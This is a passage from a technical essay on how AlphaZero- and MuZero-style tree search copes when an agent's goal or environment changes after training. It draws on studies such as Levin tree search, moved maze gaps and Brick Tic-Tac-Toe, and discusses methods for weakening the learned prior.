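PUCT's cost can be compared with that of a search that comes with a proven limit. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, introduced *Levin tree search* for deterministic problems with one player, where any solution will do. The search multiplies the priors along the path to each position to get a path probability π. It then always expands the position with the lowest cost *d*/π, where *d* is the number of positions on the path, including the starting position. It does not use value estimates. If the solution is at position *n*\*, the number of positions expanded is at most

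$$\frac{d(n^*)}{\pi(n^*)}$$

To prove this, let *K* be the solution's cost. Every position the search expands before reaching the solution has a cost of at most *K*, so the number of positions on each branch is at most *K* times the path probability at its end. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so all the branches together contain at most *K* positions.

Suppose the plan with B and D were a single-player puzzle, with the forced reply as a move of prior 1. The path has four positions and a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, so Levin tree search needs at most 40,000 expansions. A plan with three unfamiliar moves needs at most 6 million. Under PUCT, the same plans take 180,000 and 18 million simulations without an apparent loss, and far more with one. Because Levin tree search ignores values, apparent losses don't affect it, but it has to recognise a solution when it reaches one. A chess program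 in the middle of a game usually can't do this, and it also faces an opponent, so the bound is useful here mainly for comparison.

The factor of one over the path probability is hard to avoid. Orseau and Lelis (2021) proved in *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* that for any prior and any search method, there are trees on which the search must do almost this much work. A search can do better on a particular tree if it has other information, such as a good estimate of the distance to the solution, and the same paper describes an algorithm that uses such an estimate. When the goal changes, accurate values for the new goal could provide that information.

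Orseau and colleagues tested their search on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The policy network solved about 65% of the levels without search, and Levin tree search with the same network solved all 1,000. The search needed 2.7 million expansions for 998 of the levels and 6.6 million for all 1,000, so two levels took more than half of the expansions. According to the paper, this is probably because the network had learned only from the easier levels that it could solve in training. A few solutions with very low path probabilities can therefore account for most of the expansions even when the goal has not changed.

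Orseau and Lelis compared the two searches on 1,000 Sokoban test levels. PUCT solved 229 and Levin tree search solved all of them. On 1,000 puzzles from the video game *The Witness*, both solved every puzzle, but PUCT needed an average of 4,212 expansions and Levin tree search needed 520. Each method trained its own network from scratch, and PUCT had not yet learned a good policy for Sokoban when the training time ran out, so the difference reflects poorer learning as well as poorer search. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to language models, with steps of reasoning as the moves.

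### A maze with moved gaps

Tamassia and Böhmer tested agents in a maze, where they had to cross an 8 by 8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two horizontal walls stood in the way, each with a gap on the left or the right. Each agent trained on one of two layouts, left-right or right-left, and was then tested with the gaps moved. In some tests, both gaps were on the same side. In the hardest, the training layout was reversed, so the old route no longer worked.

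The network's only input is the agent's coordinates, so its recommendation and value for each square stay the same as in the old maze even when a gap has moved. The search does use the new maze's rules, so trying a move through a closed wall reveals that it is blocked. Reaching the destination in *t* steps scores 0.95^*t*, and failing to reach it within 100 steps scores 0. Even 14 steps, the minimum without walls, would score only 0.49. Each result is an average over 10 training runs with 10 test runs each.

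The study compared three agents:

- standard AlphaZero, which selects moves by PUCT;
- AlphaZero with UCT, which drops the prior but keeps the old value estimates;
- Extra-Deep Planning (EDP), the proposed method, which sets the exploration constant to zero, keeps the relevant part of the search tree after each step, and blocks any move that returns to a square already on the current path.

On the reversed mazes, standard AlphaZero performed poorly, and even relatively large budgets did not noticeably help. Without the prior, it did better in some mazes, such as those with both gaps on the same side when the agent had trained on left-right, but it still performed far worse than EDP. EDP solved both reversed mazes even with small budgets, and Tamassia and Böhmer describe its performance as optimal in all the tests.

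They then changed one part of EDP at a time on the reversed mazes.

| Change to EDP | Effect |
|---|---|
| Exploration constant of 1 instead of 0 | Clearly worse at small budgets, less so at large ones |
| New search tree after every step | Worse still, but also less so at large budgets |
| No loop blocking | Close to zero at every budget tested |

To see where the simulations went, the researchers placed the agent at a fixed square in one reversed maze and let it search a tree of 512 nodes, eight times as many as in training. Without loop blocking, the search concentrated on the corner where the old route had led and never explored beyond the wall. With loop blocking, it spread across the maze, found the destination several times and then sent most of its simulations there.

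Loops are so harmful because of the network's old values. Suppose the agent stands by a closed gap that the network still rates as eight steps from the destination, a value of 0.95^8 = 0.66. The detour starts at a square that the network rates as 20 steps away, a value of 0.36. Bumping into the wall or stepping back and forth is penalized only by the discount, so a path can waste 12 steps near the old gap before its value falls to that of the detour. With two ways to waste each step, there are 2^12, or 4,096, such paths, far more than a budget of 512 can cover. Loop blocking removes them all, whatever values the network assigns to the squares.

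The prior can't be the main cause of these failures. Tamassia and Böhmer tuned the exploration constant for both standard agents and got the best results at 0 and 0.1. At 0, the bonus disappears and PUCT and UCT become the same rule. By their description, the search also tries every available move once before it applies the selection rule, so no move has to reach a threshold before its first visit. The main part of the standard agents that remained out of date was the value estimate. Stale values can therefore keep a search stuck even when the prior has little or no influence.

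Even unlimited simulations may not fix this. Orseau and Lelis caution that the usual convergence guarantees may not hold when a program uses learned estimates instead of actual rewards.

### From moved gaps to a new goal

The maze study changed the environment but kept the goal, so it is indirect evidence about retargeting. How well its findings apply when the goal changes depends on what happens to the value estimates.

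If someone moves the destination and keeps the old value network, I expect much the same failure, because the squares around the old destination will still have high values.

The search would get no reward there and would keep returning to squares that the network rates highly. Nobody has reported this test, although it would need only a small change to the published code.

If the new values are correct, as they roughly are in must-win chess with a win/draw/loss network, the trap disappears and only the old prior remains a problem. The maze is too easy a test of that problem, because an agent with four moves per square can try them all, while a chess program with about 35 moves per position depends on its prior to look far ahead. The maze results therefore probably understate the harm an old prior does in a large game.

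How well EDP's remedies work also depends on the task. Go and Tic-Tac-Toe positions don't normally repeat, so loop blocking would help little there. Greedy search worked in the maze because it soon got deep enough to find that the old route was closed. In a long game where the network's value estimates are wrong, a greedy search could follow a bad line for dozens of moves without reaching anything that contradicts them.

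### A brick in a different place

Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, also changed the environment and kept the goal, but in a two-player game. The players try to get four in a row on a 7 by 7 board where a brick blocks one square. The first player can always force a win. Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick in the centre, using 100 simulations per move, and tested it as first player against a conventional program that looks two moves ahead and uses a handwritten evaluation.

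AlphaZero won all 100 games with the brick in the centre, even without search, but lost all 100 when the brick was moved diagonally by one square, even with 1,000 simulations per move. Because the scores are so uniform, the programs may have repeated much the same game, so the 100 losses are probably not independent. A broader test covered all 49 brick positions with 10 games each.

| Brick positions in training | Games won with 100 simulations | Games won with 1,000 simulations |
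|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

More search corrected many of the network's errors but not all of them, and training on three brick positions with 100 simulations worked better than training on one with 1,000. The cause here differs from that in the maze. Tan and Motani show that the winning sequence for the central brick still works after the brick has moved to the test square, but the network, which had been trained with the brick in only one place, apparently no longer produced it. A new goal on a familiar board would cause the opposite problem, because the network would reliably produce a plan that no longer works.

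### How far policy and value disagree before the goal changes

AlphaZero's policy and value networks can disagree even under the original goal, because the loss function trains each output separately and has no term requiring them to be consistent. If the policy network recommends moves that the value network rates as poor after a goal change, that does not by itself show that the change caused damage. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) measured the disagreement in three small games for which the correct value of a position can be calculated.

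In ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, AlphaZero played optimally, but its value estimates had a squared error above 3, out of a maximum of 4, in about 4% of legal positions. Such an error means that the network confidently predicts a loss in a won position, or the reverse. In some of these positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value estimate predicted defeat. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Search hid these errors because the program could play perfectly without relying on those estimates.

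To measure disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the values of the positions after each move into a second set of move probabilities:

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(b)}}$$

They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from AlphaZero's policy to this one. They define AlphaZero's policy as the distribution of visits after a search, not the prior alone. For larger games, they made AlphaZero play its least recommended moves and collected endgame positions where the squared value error was above 1.

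| Game | Positions collected | Average squared value error | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe on a 4 by 4 board | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.41 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 0.975 |

These are averages over positions selected for their errors, so they are a poor guide to typical play. Even a perfect network would have a divergence above zero. Suppose a Connect Four position has one winning move and six that draw. With exact values, the formula gives the winning move a probability of only 0.31, so a policy that always plays it has a divergence of 1.17, more than the measured average. Some of the disagreement is real, though, since a modified training method that sometimes chose moves by their values, and added rotated or mirrored positions with inconsistent estimates, reduced the divergence to 0.327 and 0.425 on the same positions.

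Anyone who measures such a disagreement after a goal change therefore needs to compare it with the disagreement on the same positions before the change. The choice of positions also matters, because a search for a new goal will often enter positions that the old player avoided. Grupen and colleagues found that the value estimates were least accurate in these positions, even for the old goal. Calculating a new score from the old forecasts, as in must-win chess, carries those errors over.

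## MuZero: when the model of the world was also learned for the old goal

In all the examples so far, the search used the true rules of the game. A chess engine with an outdated prior still computes correctly where each piece lands, and the maze agents ran into closed walls because their search used the layout of the new maze. MuZero searches with a model of the game that it learned in training. The old goal shaped that model too, so the search can fail at a new goal even if it examines the right moves.

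### What MuZero learns in place of the rules

During a search, AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise and score a finished game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all of this with a neural network that has three parts:

- The representation function turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a set of numbers, the *hidden state*.
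- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a move, and outputs the next hidden state and the reward for the move.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy prior and a value estimate.

The search uses the real screen only at the root. Every other position in the tree is a hidden state that the dynamics function computed from the one before it.

To train the network, DeepMind took stretches of recorded games, fed the moves MuZero had played into the dynamics function for five steps, and compared the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets. The loss never compares a hidden state with the real position, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the transitions from one state to the next have no training target of their own. *OptionZero* (2025), a more recent program based on MuZero, uses the same three kinds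 of prediction loss.

MuZero's search never uses a rule for scoring finished games, which removes one way of changing the goal. The search uses the network's predictions even after the game has ended, and can continue past the final position. If a draw now counts as a loss, the search will still give a drawn ending the same value as before, unless someone retrains the network or changes its outputs.

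MuZero's policy prior also partly replaces the rules of the game. MuZero excludes illegal moves only at the root, where the program can query the real game. Deeper in the tree it relies on the network, which quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in training. If a programmer gives all moves equal probability inside the tree, the search will therefore consider illegal moves too. In chess, it could examine a line in which a rook jumps over a pawn. The dynamics function has never been trained on such a move but will still output a hidden state for it, and the search will treat the value of that state like any other. Legal moves that the old player almost never made pose a similar problem, because the dynamics function has had little training on them.

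### Value equivalence

A model can be wrong about the world and still give the right answers for one goal. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. They start from the calculation that a planner uses to look one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

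Here *s* is the current state, π the policy, *r* the immediate reward and *p* the probability of each next state *s*′. The function *v* assigns a value to every state, and γ is the discount factor. The calculation gives the average immediate reward plus the average discounted value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result under both models, in every state, for every policy and value function in the sets.

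Fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and value functions grow. Suppose a game has 10 states and 4 actions, and the rewards are known. Its transition table has 400 probabilities, but only 360 can vary freely because the probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1. If a model only has to be value equivalent for 4 independent policies and 5 independent value functions, Grimm and colleagues' formula still allows up to 200 degrees of freedom. With the same 4 policies and 10 independent value functions, it allows none, so every transition probability in the model must be correct.

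This freedom is useful when the goal stays the same, because a network of limited size need not use capacity on irrelevant detail. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes such models as able to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. But a new goal may depend on those aspects.

### A door whose colour did not matter

Suppose a player in a simple video game stands in front of a red door with five coins behind it. Pulling a lever next to the door turns the door blue, with no penalty and no effect on the coins. MuZero learns to play for coins. Someone then replaces that goal with a new one, in which leaving through a blue door earns 1 point and leaving through a red door earns 0.

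Suppose a model is wrong about the lever and predicts that the door stays red. The table shows the undiscounted value a planner calculates for each action.

| Goal and action | True rules | Model that ignores the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, pull the lever | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Coins, leave the lever alone | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Blue door, pull the lever | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Blue door, leave the lever alone | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

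For coins, the wrong model is value equivalent to the true rules, so training on coins will never correct it. The policy targets don't help either, because the best moves afterwards are the same whether or not the player pulls the lever. Colour would affect the number of coins only if the player behaved differently at red and blue doors, and training doesn't reward that.

With AlphaZero, rewriting the score would be enough in this game. The search would apply the true rules, find that pulling the lever leads to the blue door, and choose to pull it. With MuZero, the programmer might train a new network to score hidden states. But if the dynamics function produces the same hidden state whether or not the player pulls the lever, this network has to give both actions the same value. If half the doors in its training games were blue, it would learn to output about 0.5 for both. Neither more simulations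 nor a better prior would separate the two actions.

MuZero may keep the door's colour even if its predictions do not require it, since the representation function receives the real screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the hidden states as free to represent whatever helps to predict current and future values and policies, so whether a particular fact is kept is partly a matter of chance. A programmer can check by training a small network to predict the colour from the hidden state after a few imagined steps.

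### Prediction errors away from the old policy

The learned model may be wrong even about facts that matter to the old goal, in parts of the game that the old player seldom visited. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and Oliehoek (2024) measured this by training 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and 10 or 20 on the Atari game Breakout (the paper gives both numbers). They saved each agent at several points during training.

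To test a model, they fed it a sequence of actions and compared the rewards it predicted with the rewards those actions would really earn:

$$\text{error} = \left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\right|$$

The real rewards are *r*, the predicted ones are *r̂*, and *h* is the number of steps. In Cart Pole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up. If the model predicts the pole will stay up for eight steps but it falls after five, the error is 3, ignoring the discount.

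He and colleagues first evaluated the policy that had collected the training data, for which a model should be most accurate. Predictions one or two steps ahead were close to perfect, but the error grew steadily up to the longest distance used in training (10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for their own agents' behaviour.

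They then tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three games and at all stages of training. The pattern became clearer as training went on, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

Many of those sequences are ones no sensible player would choose, so they also tested models on better policies. They used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, stronger policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. The mismatch between stages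 was more pronounced with predictions 50 steps ahead.

In this last test, both policies pursued the same goal. A policy for a new goal would often differ more from the training data than a later version of the old policy does, so I expect the errors to be at least as large, though the experiment did not test this.

### Searching with and without the learned prior

To see how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the search with either the learned model or the true rules, and with either the learned prior or a uniform one. They replaced the value network with random play-outs inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model rather than learned value estimates. The search could look 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

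| Game | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some degree after some training, but much worse than with the true rules | Beats the policy network alone given enough simulations, but the gain is small compared with the true rules |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | As in Cart Pole |
| Breakout | Fails completely | Improves with more simulations but does not beat the policy network alone |

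In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one did more damage under the learned model than under the true rules. Extra simulations quickly made up for the missing prior under the true rules, as one would expect if the prior only saves time, but not under the learned model. In Breakout, however, the gap between the two priors was no larger under the learned model. Search with the learned model and a uniform prior failed completely there, so search with the true rules presumably also depended heavily on the prior.

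He et al. checked their explanation on Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps. The search stayed closer to actions with high prior probability when it used the learned prior than when it used a uniform one, which made it spread out. The model also predicted rewards along the simulated paths more accurately with the learned prior.

In MuZero, the prior therefore narrows the search, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps it in the part of the game where the model is accurate. Suppose a position has one familiar move worth 0.5, which the model evaluates correctly, and 30 unfamiliar moves that are each really worth 0.3. If the model's errors on the unfamiliar moves are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of its 30 estimates will average about 0.71. If each of these moves has a prior of 0.001, a search of 800 simulations with the constants used earlier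 tries none of them and plays the familiar move. With a uniform prior, it tries them all and will usually prefer one that the model overrates. More simulations won't necessarily help, since they use the same faulty model.

Removing the prior to free the search from the old goal therefore exposes the search to the learned model's errors. A longer search has a similar effect, because visit counts move away from the prior with more simulations. In AlphaZero, a longer search at least tries the neglected moves under the true rules.

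These experiments used small, deterministic games and public reimplementations of MuZero. DeepMind's version did much better in Go, where it matched a search that used the true rules even at 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. That search kept its learned prior and original goal, so the result shows that the model can be very accurate near familiar play but does not test it elsewhere. In *Propositions*, a list of claims that accompanies his doctoral dissertation, Jinke He concludes that MuZero's success "cannot be simply understood as AlphaZero plus a learned model".

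### How much search adds after training

An earlier DeepMind study suggests that much of MuZero's search is useful mainly during training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, Sokoban and Go on a 9 by 9 board. They restricted search and scored each version on a scale from 0% for a randomly initialised policy to 100% for the full program.

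| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets came from looking one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

Search after training added about 10 points in this comparison. The gain was 7.4 points in a second analysis, which left out Go. Most tasks benefited only slightly, but Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a jointed arm, benefited strongly. Later, He and colleagues found that search after training substantially improved their agents in all three games, so the size of the gain depends on the task and on how well the policy network has learned it.

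More search sometimes made play worse. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the ordinary budget of 10 to 50. Using the true simulator instead of the learned model typically raised the score by only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an outlier whose score more than doubled at 625 simulations, though the simulator revealed information that is not on the screen, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

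Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which examines all actions at one depth before going deeper and does not use the prior. Performance fell sharply, even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, an agent with five simulations tries each of the five actions once and picks the one with the highest value estimate. It did far worse than an agent that simply followed the policy network. The simulator's transitions were correct, so the errors must have come from the value network, which appears to be unreliable for actions the policy rarely chooses. Grupen and colleagues found a similar weakness in AlphaZero, so its prior could also be protecting it from errors, even though it searches with the exact rules.

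Even if search adds little under the old goal, it could matter more under a new one, where it has to find moves that the policy network does not recommend. The model and the value estimates are least accurate for those same moves.

Hamrick and colleagues came closer to this situation by testing agents for Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, in mazes they had never seen, though the goal stayed the same. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which the score dropped sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes, but the score levelled off well below what an agent trained directly on the new mazes would reach.

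### A test with a changed reward

In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) changed MuZero's rewards, although they also allowed some retraining. They used Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and gave it two end points, the top of the hill and the bottom of the valley. In the first stage of training, the top was worth 4 points and the bottom 2, so the car should head for the top from most places. They then cut the top's reward to 1 and trained the agent only in a small area near the top, from which the car could not escape. Finally, they let it train everywhere and measured how long it took to start heading for the bottom.

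An agent with an accurate model and good planning should switch to the bottom at once. It has learned that the top is now worth 1, it had already learned how to reach the bottom, and the car still moves the same way. *Regret* is the sum of the training steps after the change, each weighted by the share of test runs in which the agent fails to reach the bottom. An immediate switch gives a regret of zero.

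| Method | Share of noise in the root prior | Regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa (learns values without a model) | – | 7.30 |
| MuZero | 0.1 | 5.93 |
| MuZero | 0.2 | 2.24 |
| MuZero | 0.4 | 4.35 |

MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but not immediately. Doubling its budget from 50 to 100 simulations made no substantial difference. Adding somewhat more random noise to the prior at the root helped, but with a noise share of 0.6 or higher, MuZero no longer learned the correct policy.

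The experiment does not isolate the cause. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that parts of MuZero's predictions depend on the policy it followed in training. They illustrated this with simple tabular agents in a grid world. An agent that learned where each action leads in a single step had a regret of 1.68. Another learned where it would be after five steps if it kept following its usual policy, and its regret was 34.77 because its predictions assumed the old route. MuZero's dynamics function predicts one step at a time, but its value estimate depends on what the old policy would do next. The car needs 80 to 120 steps to reach an end point, which is farther than a search of 50 simulations can reach, so those estimates probably had a large influence on its choices.

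If the weights had stayed frozen after the first stage, MuZero could not have learned that the top was now worth less. A programmer could correct the reward for reaching the top by hand, but the value estimates far from the top would still reflect the old reward. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) identifies the main difficulty as carrying information about a new reward to parts of the environment that the agent has not recently visited.

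### Models built for reuse

Some learned models should be easier to reuse because their training does not depend on a reward. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes how an agent can learn to predict the consequences of its actions before it has a task, then use those predictions to compare actions once it receives a reward. In the door example, a model trained to predict the next screen would have to predict the door's colour, because getting the colour wrong would increase its loss.

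The same work also describes VISR, which learns features that the agent can control and policies for controlling them, all without rewards. When a new task arrives, VISR uses a brief sample of rewards to estimate how much each feature matters, then combines the policies it already has. As with KataGo's extra outputs, this works only for goals that the features can express.

MuZero can also learn to predict observations if it is trained with an added loss term for them. Guei, Ju and colleagues did this in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* to interpret the hidden states of agents trained on two board games and three Atari games. Hamrick and colleagues had tried a similar change, which made the model slightly more accurate but did not qualitatively change MuZero's behaviour. However, they tested it on the old goals, for which an ordinary MuZero already keeps most of the information it needs. The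 benefit should be larger for a new goal that depends on something the old one ignored, but no published experiment appears to have tested this with a frozen MuZero.

A programmer who has a simulator can use it in place of the dynamics function and run the representation function on each simulated screen. The search can then get the door's colour from the screen and detect illegal moves and finished games, as AlphaZero does. The old prior and value estimates remain, and the Minipacman results suggest they would still limit how well the agent plays.

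## Weakening or replacing the prior without retraining it

Weakening MuZero's prior can do harm, because the prior partly protects the search from errors in the learned model. In a program that searches with the true rules and has accurate values for the new goal, the old prior is the main remaining obstacle. A programmer can weaken, replace or bypass it without changing the network's weights.

One example illustrates most of these changes. In a position with 30 legal moves, the old prior gives move A a probability of 0.971 and each of the other 29 moves 0.001. One of those 29, B, is the best move under the new goal. B is now worth 0.9, A is worth 0.5, and the remaining 28 moves are worth 0.4 each. As before, *c* is 1.25 and untried moves start with a value of 0. Without any of these changes, the search first tries B after about 162,000 simulations.

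### Raising the temperature or mixing in a uniform distribution

Both changes replace *P*(*a*) in the PUCT formula with a flatter distribution. Temperature scaling raises each *P*(*a*) to the power 1/*T*, just as AlphaGo Zero raises each visit count *N*(*a*) to the power 1/τ, so a *T* above 1 shrinks the ratios between the probabilities.

Uniform mixing takes a small share ε of the probability from every move in proportion to its prior and divides it equally among all |*A*| legal moves:

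$$P_\varepsilon(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}$$

With ε at 10%, B's prior becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1/30, or about 0.0042. The short formula for the first-visit threshold gives (0.5 / (1.25 × 0.0042))², or about 8,900 simulations when computed with the unrounded prior. Including A's bonus raises this to about 9,300.

| Change | Prior of B | First try of B | Prior of the other 28 moves together |
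|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | about 162,000 | 3% |
| 10% uniform | 0.0042 | about 9,300 | 12% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.0079 | about 2,800 | 22% |
| Temperature 2 | 0.0166 | about 640 | 47% |

Mixing in a 10% uniform share cuts the number of simulations before the search first tries B by a factor of 17, but that number is still far above the 800 simulations in a search. The uniform share would have to exceed 40% for the search to try B within 800 simulations. The program would also need about 18,700 simulations before B had more visits than A and became the move it plays.

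The root needs few extra simulations. The 28 bad moves reach their threshold when B does, and each takes four visits before its score drops below A's. Even if the search tries B last, it uses only 112 simulations on the bad moves first.

Weakening the prior can divert a much larger share of simulations from the favourite moves deeper in the tree, especially if untried moves start at about the same value as the favourite. When all the values are equal, PUCT divides the visits in proportion to the prior. With the old prior, about 75% of the simulations would still follow the favourite moves ten moves down. With 10% mixing at every position, 27% would, and at a temperature of 2, only about 0.14% would. Changing the prior only at the root avoids this loss of depth, but it doesn't help with a plan that needs a second unfamiliar move. If B led to a gain only after another move with a prior of 0.001,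 and looked no worse than A until then, the search would need about 160 million simulations with the old prior and about two million with 10% mixing at every position.

Temperature keeps the moves in their old order, which is useful if the old prior ranks the needed move low but above the hopeless ones. It helps little when the move's prior is close to zero. If B's prior were one in a million, a temperature of 2 would raise it only to about 0.0005, and the short formula would give 560,000 simulations. Mixing in 10% of a uniform distribution gives every move a prior of at least 0.0033 and would lower the threshold to about 14,400 simulations.

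### Random noise at the root

AlphaZero's training noise is a form of mixing in which the added share is random and uneven:

$$P'(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(a) + \varepsilon\,\eta(a)$$

The numbers η(*a*) come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random probabilities that add up to 1. AlphaZero set ε to 0.25. In chess, it used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3, which puts most of the noise on a few moves in each search.

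Because noise is spread unevenly, it can work with a search budget at which uniform mixing has no effect. With a uniform share of 25%, the search would first try B after about 2,100 simulations, so a search of 800 would never reach it. With noise of the same total weight, B has about a 19% chance of getting enough extra probability to be tried within 800 simulations, and about a 13% chance of being tried early enough to become the most visited move.

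Such odds are good enough in training, where the program meets similar positions thousands of times, but in a match it may need the move only once. Noise is also as likely to promote bad moves as good ones. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that adding noise to an already optimal policy network can make the program play worse.

### A larger exploration constant

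Raising *c* makes the search explore more, but the network's prior also guides the additional exploration, as Tamassia and Böhmer noted when they considered this for their changed mazes. A larger *c* makes the search try a low-prior move sooner. It also strengthens the prior's influence on how the search distributes its visits, because *c* multiplies every move's exploration bonus, including that of the move the prior favours.

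The earlier two-move position shows both effects. Move A has a prior of 0.99 and a value of 0.5, and move B has a prior of 0.01.

| | *c* = 1.25 | *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First try of B | 1,793 | about 260 |
| B becomes the most visited move if it is worth 0.9 | 3,587 | about 600 |
| B becomes the most visited move if it is worth 0.51 | about 60,000 | about 960,000 |

If B is much better than A, the larger constant clearly helps. If B is only slightly better, the program needs 16 times as many simulations before it plays B, although it first tries B much sooner. With an extremely large constant, the values would hardly matter and the visits would be distributed according to the old prior.

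Lowering *c* has the opposite problem. The search follows the values more closely once it has them, but it takes longer to try moves with low priors. By the short formula, a search with *c* = 0.1 first tries B at 250,000 simulations. The greedy search with loop blocking could set *c* to zero because it tried every move in a position once before applying the formula.

### Searching without a prior

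UCT removes *P*(*a*) from the bonus altogether:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}$$

In the position with 30 moves, UCT finds B quickly. With *c* at 1.25 and a budget of 800, B gets about 210 visits, A gets 27, and each of the other 28 moves gets about 20. The program therefore plays B, but uses 70% of its simulations on moves worse than both A and B.

The loss of depth is more serious. If the opponent also has 30 replies to B, the 210 visits average about 7 per reply, which is too few to try every answer to any of them. UCT works in this example because one visit shows that B is good. If B's strength only becomes clear five moves later, the search is unlikely to reach that depth.

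*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that UCT's visit counts, like PUCT's, approximate a compromise between favoring high-value moves and staying close to a fixed distribution, which for UCT is uniform. A short search therefore gives hopeless moves many more visits than their values justify.

### A new prior from a one-step look

If the new value function is good, a programmer can use it to build a prior. The program plays each legal move *a* on a copy of the board and evaluates the resulting position under the new goal as *v*(*a*). It then divides each value by a temperature *T* and converts the results into probabilities with the formula that Grupen and colleagues used, without a temperature, to compare policy and value.

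At *T* = 0.1, B gets 83% of the probability in the example, so the search starts with it. The program can also keep the old prior and multiply each *P*(*a*) by *e*^(*v*(*a*)/*T*) before rescaling. B's prior then rises from 0.1% to 5.3%, and the search first tries it after about 90 simulations. Moves that rightly had a low prior under the old network keep a low one unless their new values are higher than those of other moves.

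Nobody seems to have tested a one-step prior for a changed goal. The method needs one evaluation per legal move. At the root, this uses only 30 of 800 evaluations, but doing it at every position would use up the budget after about 26 positions. The method also fails when a good move looks bad at first. A pawn sacrifice, for example, would get a low value after one step, so its new prior might be no better than the old one. Errors in the value function also do more damage, because the search uses the same estimates to choose which moves to examine and to judge them.

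### Gumbel search

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search of AlphaZero and MuZero to work with very few simulations. Their versions, Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero, search only a random sample of the moves at the root.

1. The program takes the policy network's raw score for each move, whose differences are the differences between the logarithms of the priors, and adds a random number *g*(*a*) from the Gumbel distribution.
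2. It keeps the *m* moves with the highest sums. This is equivalent to drawing *m* moves from the prior one after another without replacement.
3. It divides the budget among these moves by *sequential halving*. Every remaining move gets the same number of visits, then the program discards the worse half and repeats the process.
4. It plays the move with the highest sum of the raw score, the same random number *g*(*a*) and a rescaled value.

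Once a move is in the sample, the old prior does little to keep the program from playing it. With 16 sampled moves and 800 simulations, the search runs four rounds of 200. Each move gets about 12 visits in the first round, and each survivor gets 25, 50 and 100 in the later ones. In board games, the rescaled value in the last step is the move's average value times a multiplier, which is 50 plus the highest visit count. At the end of the search, the multiplier is about 237. The old prior gives A a lead of 6.9 in raw score over B, so, leaving the random numbers aside, the program chooses B over A if B's average value is higher by more than about 0.03.

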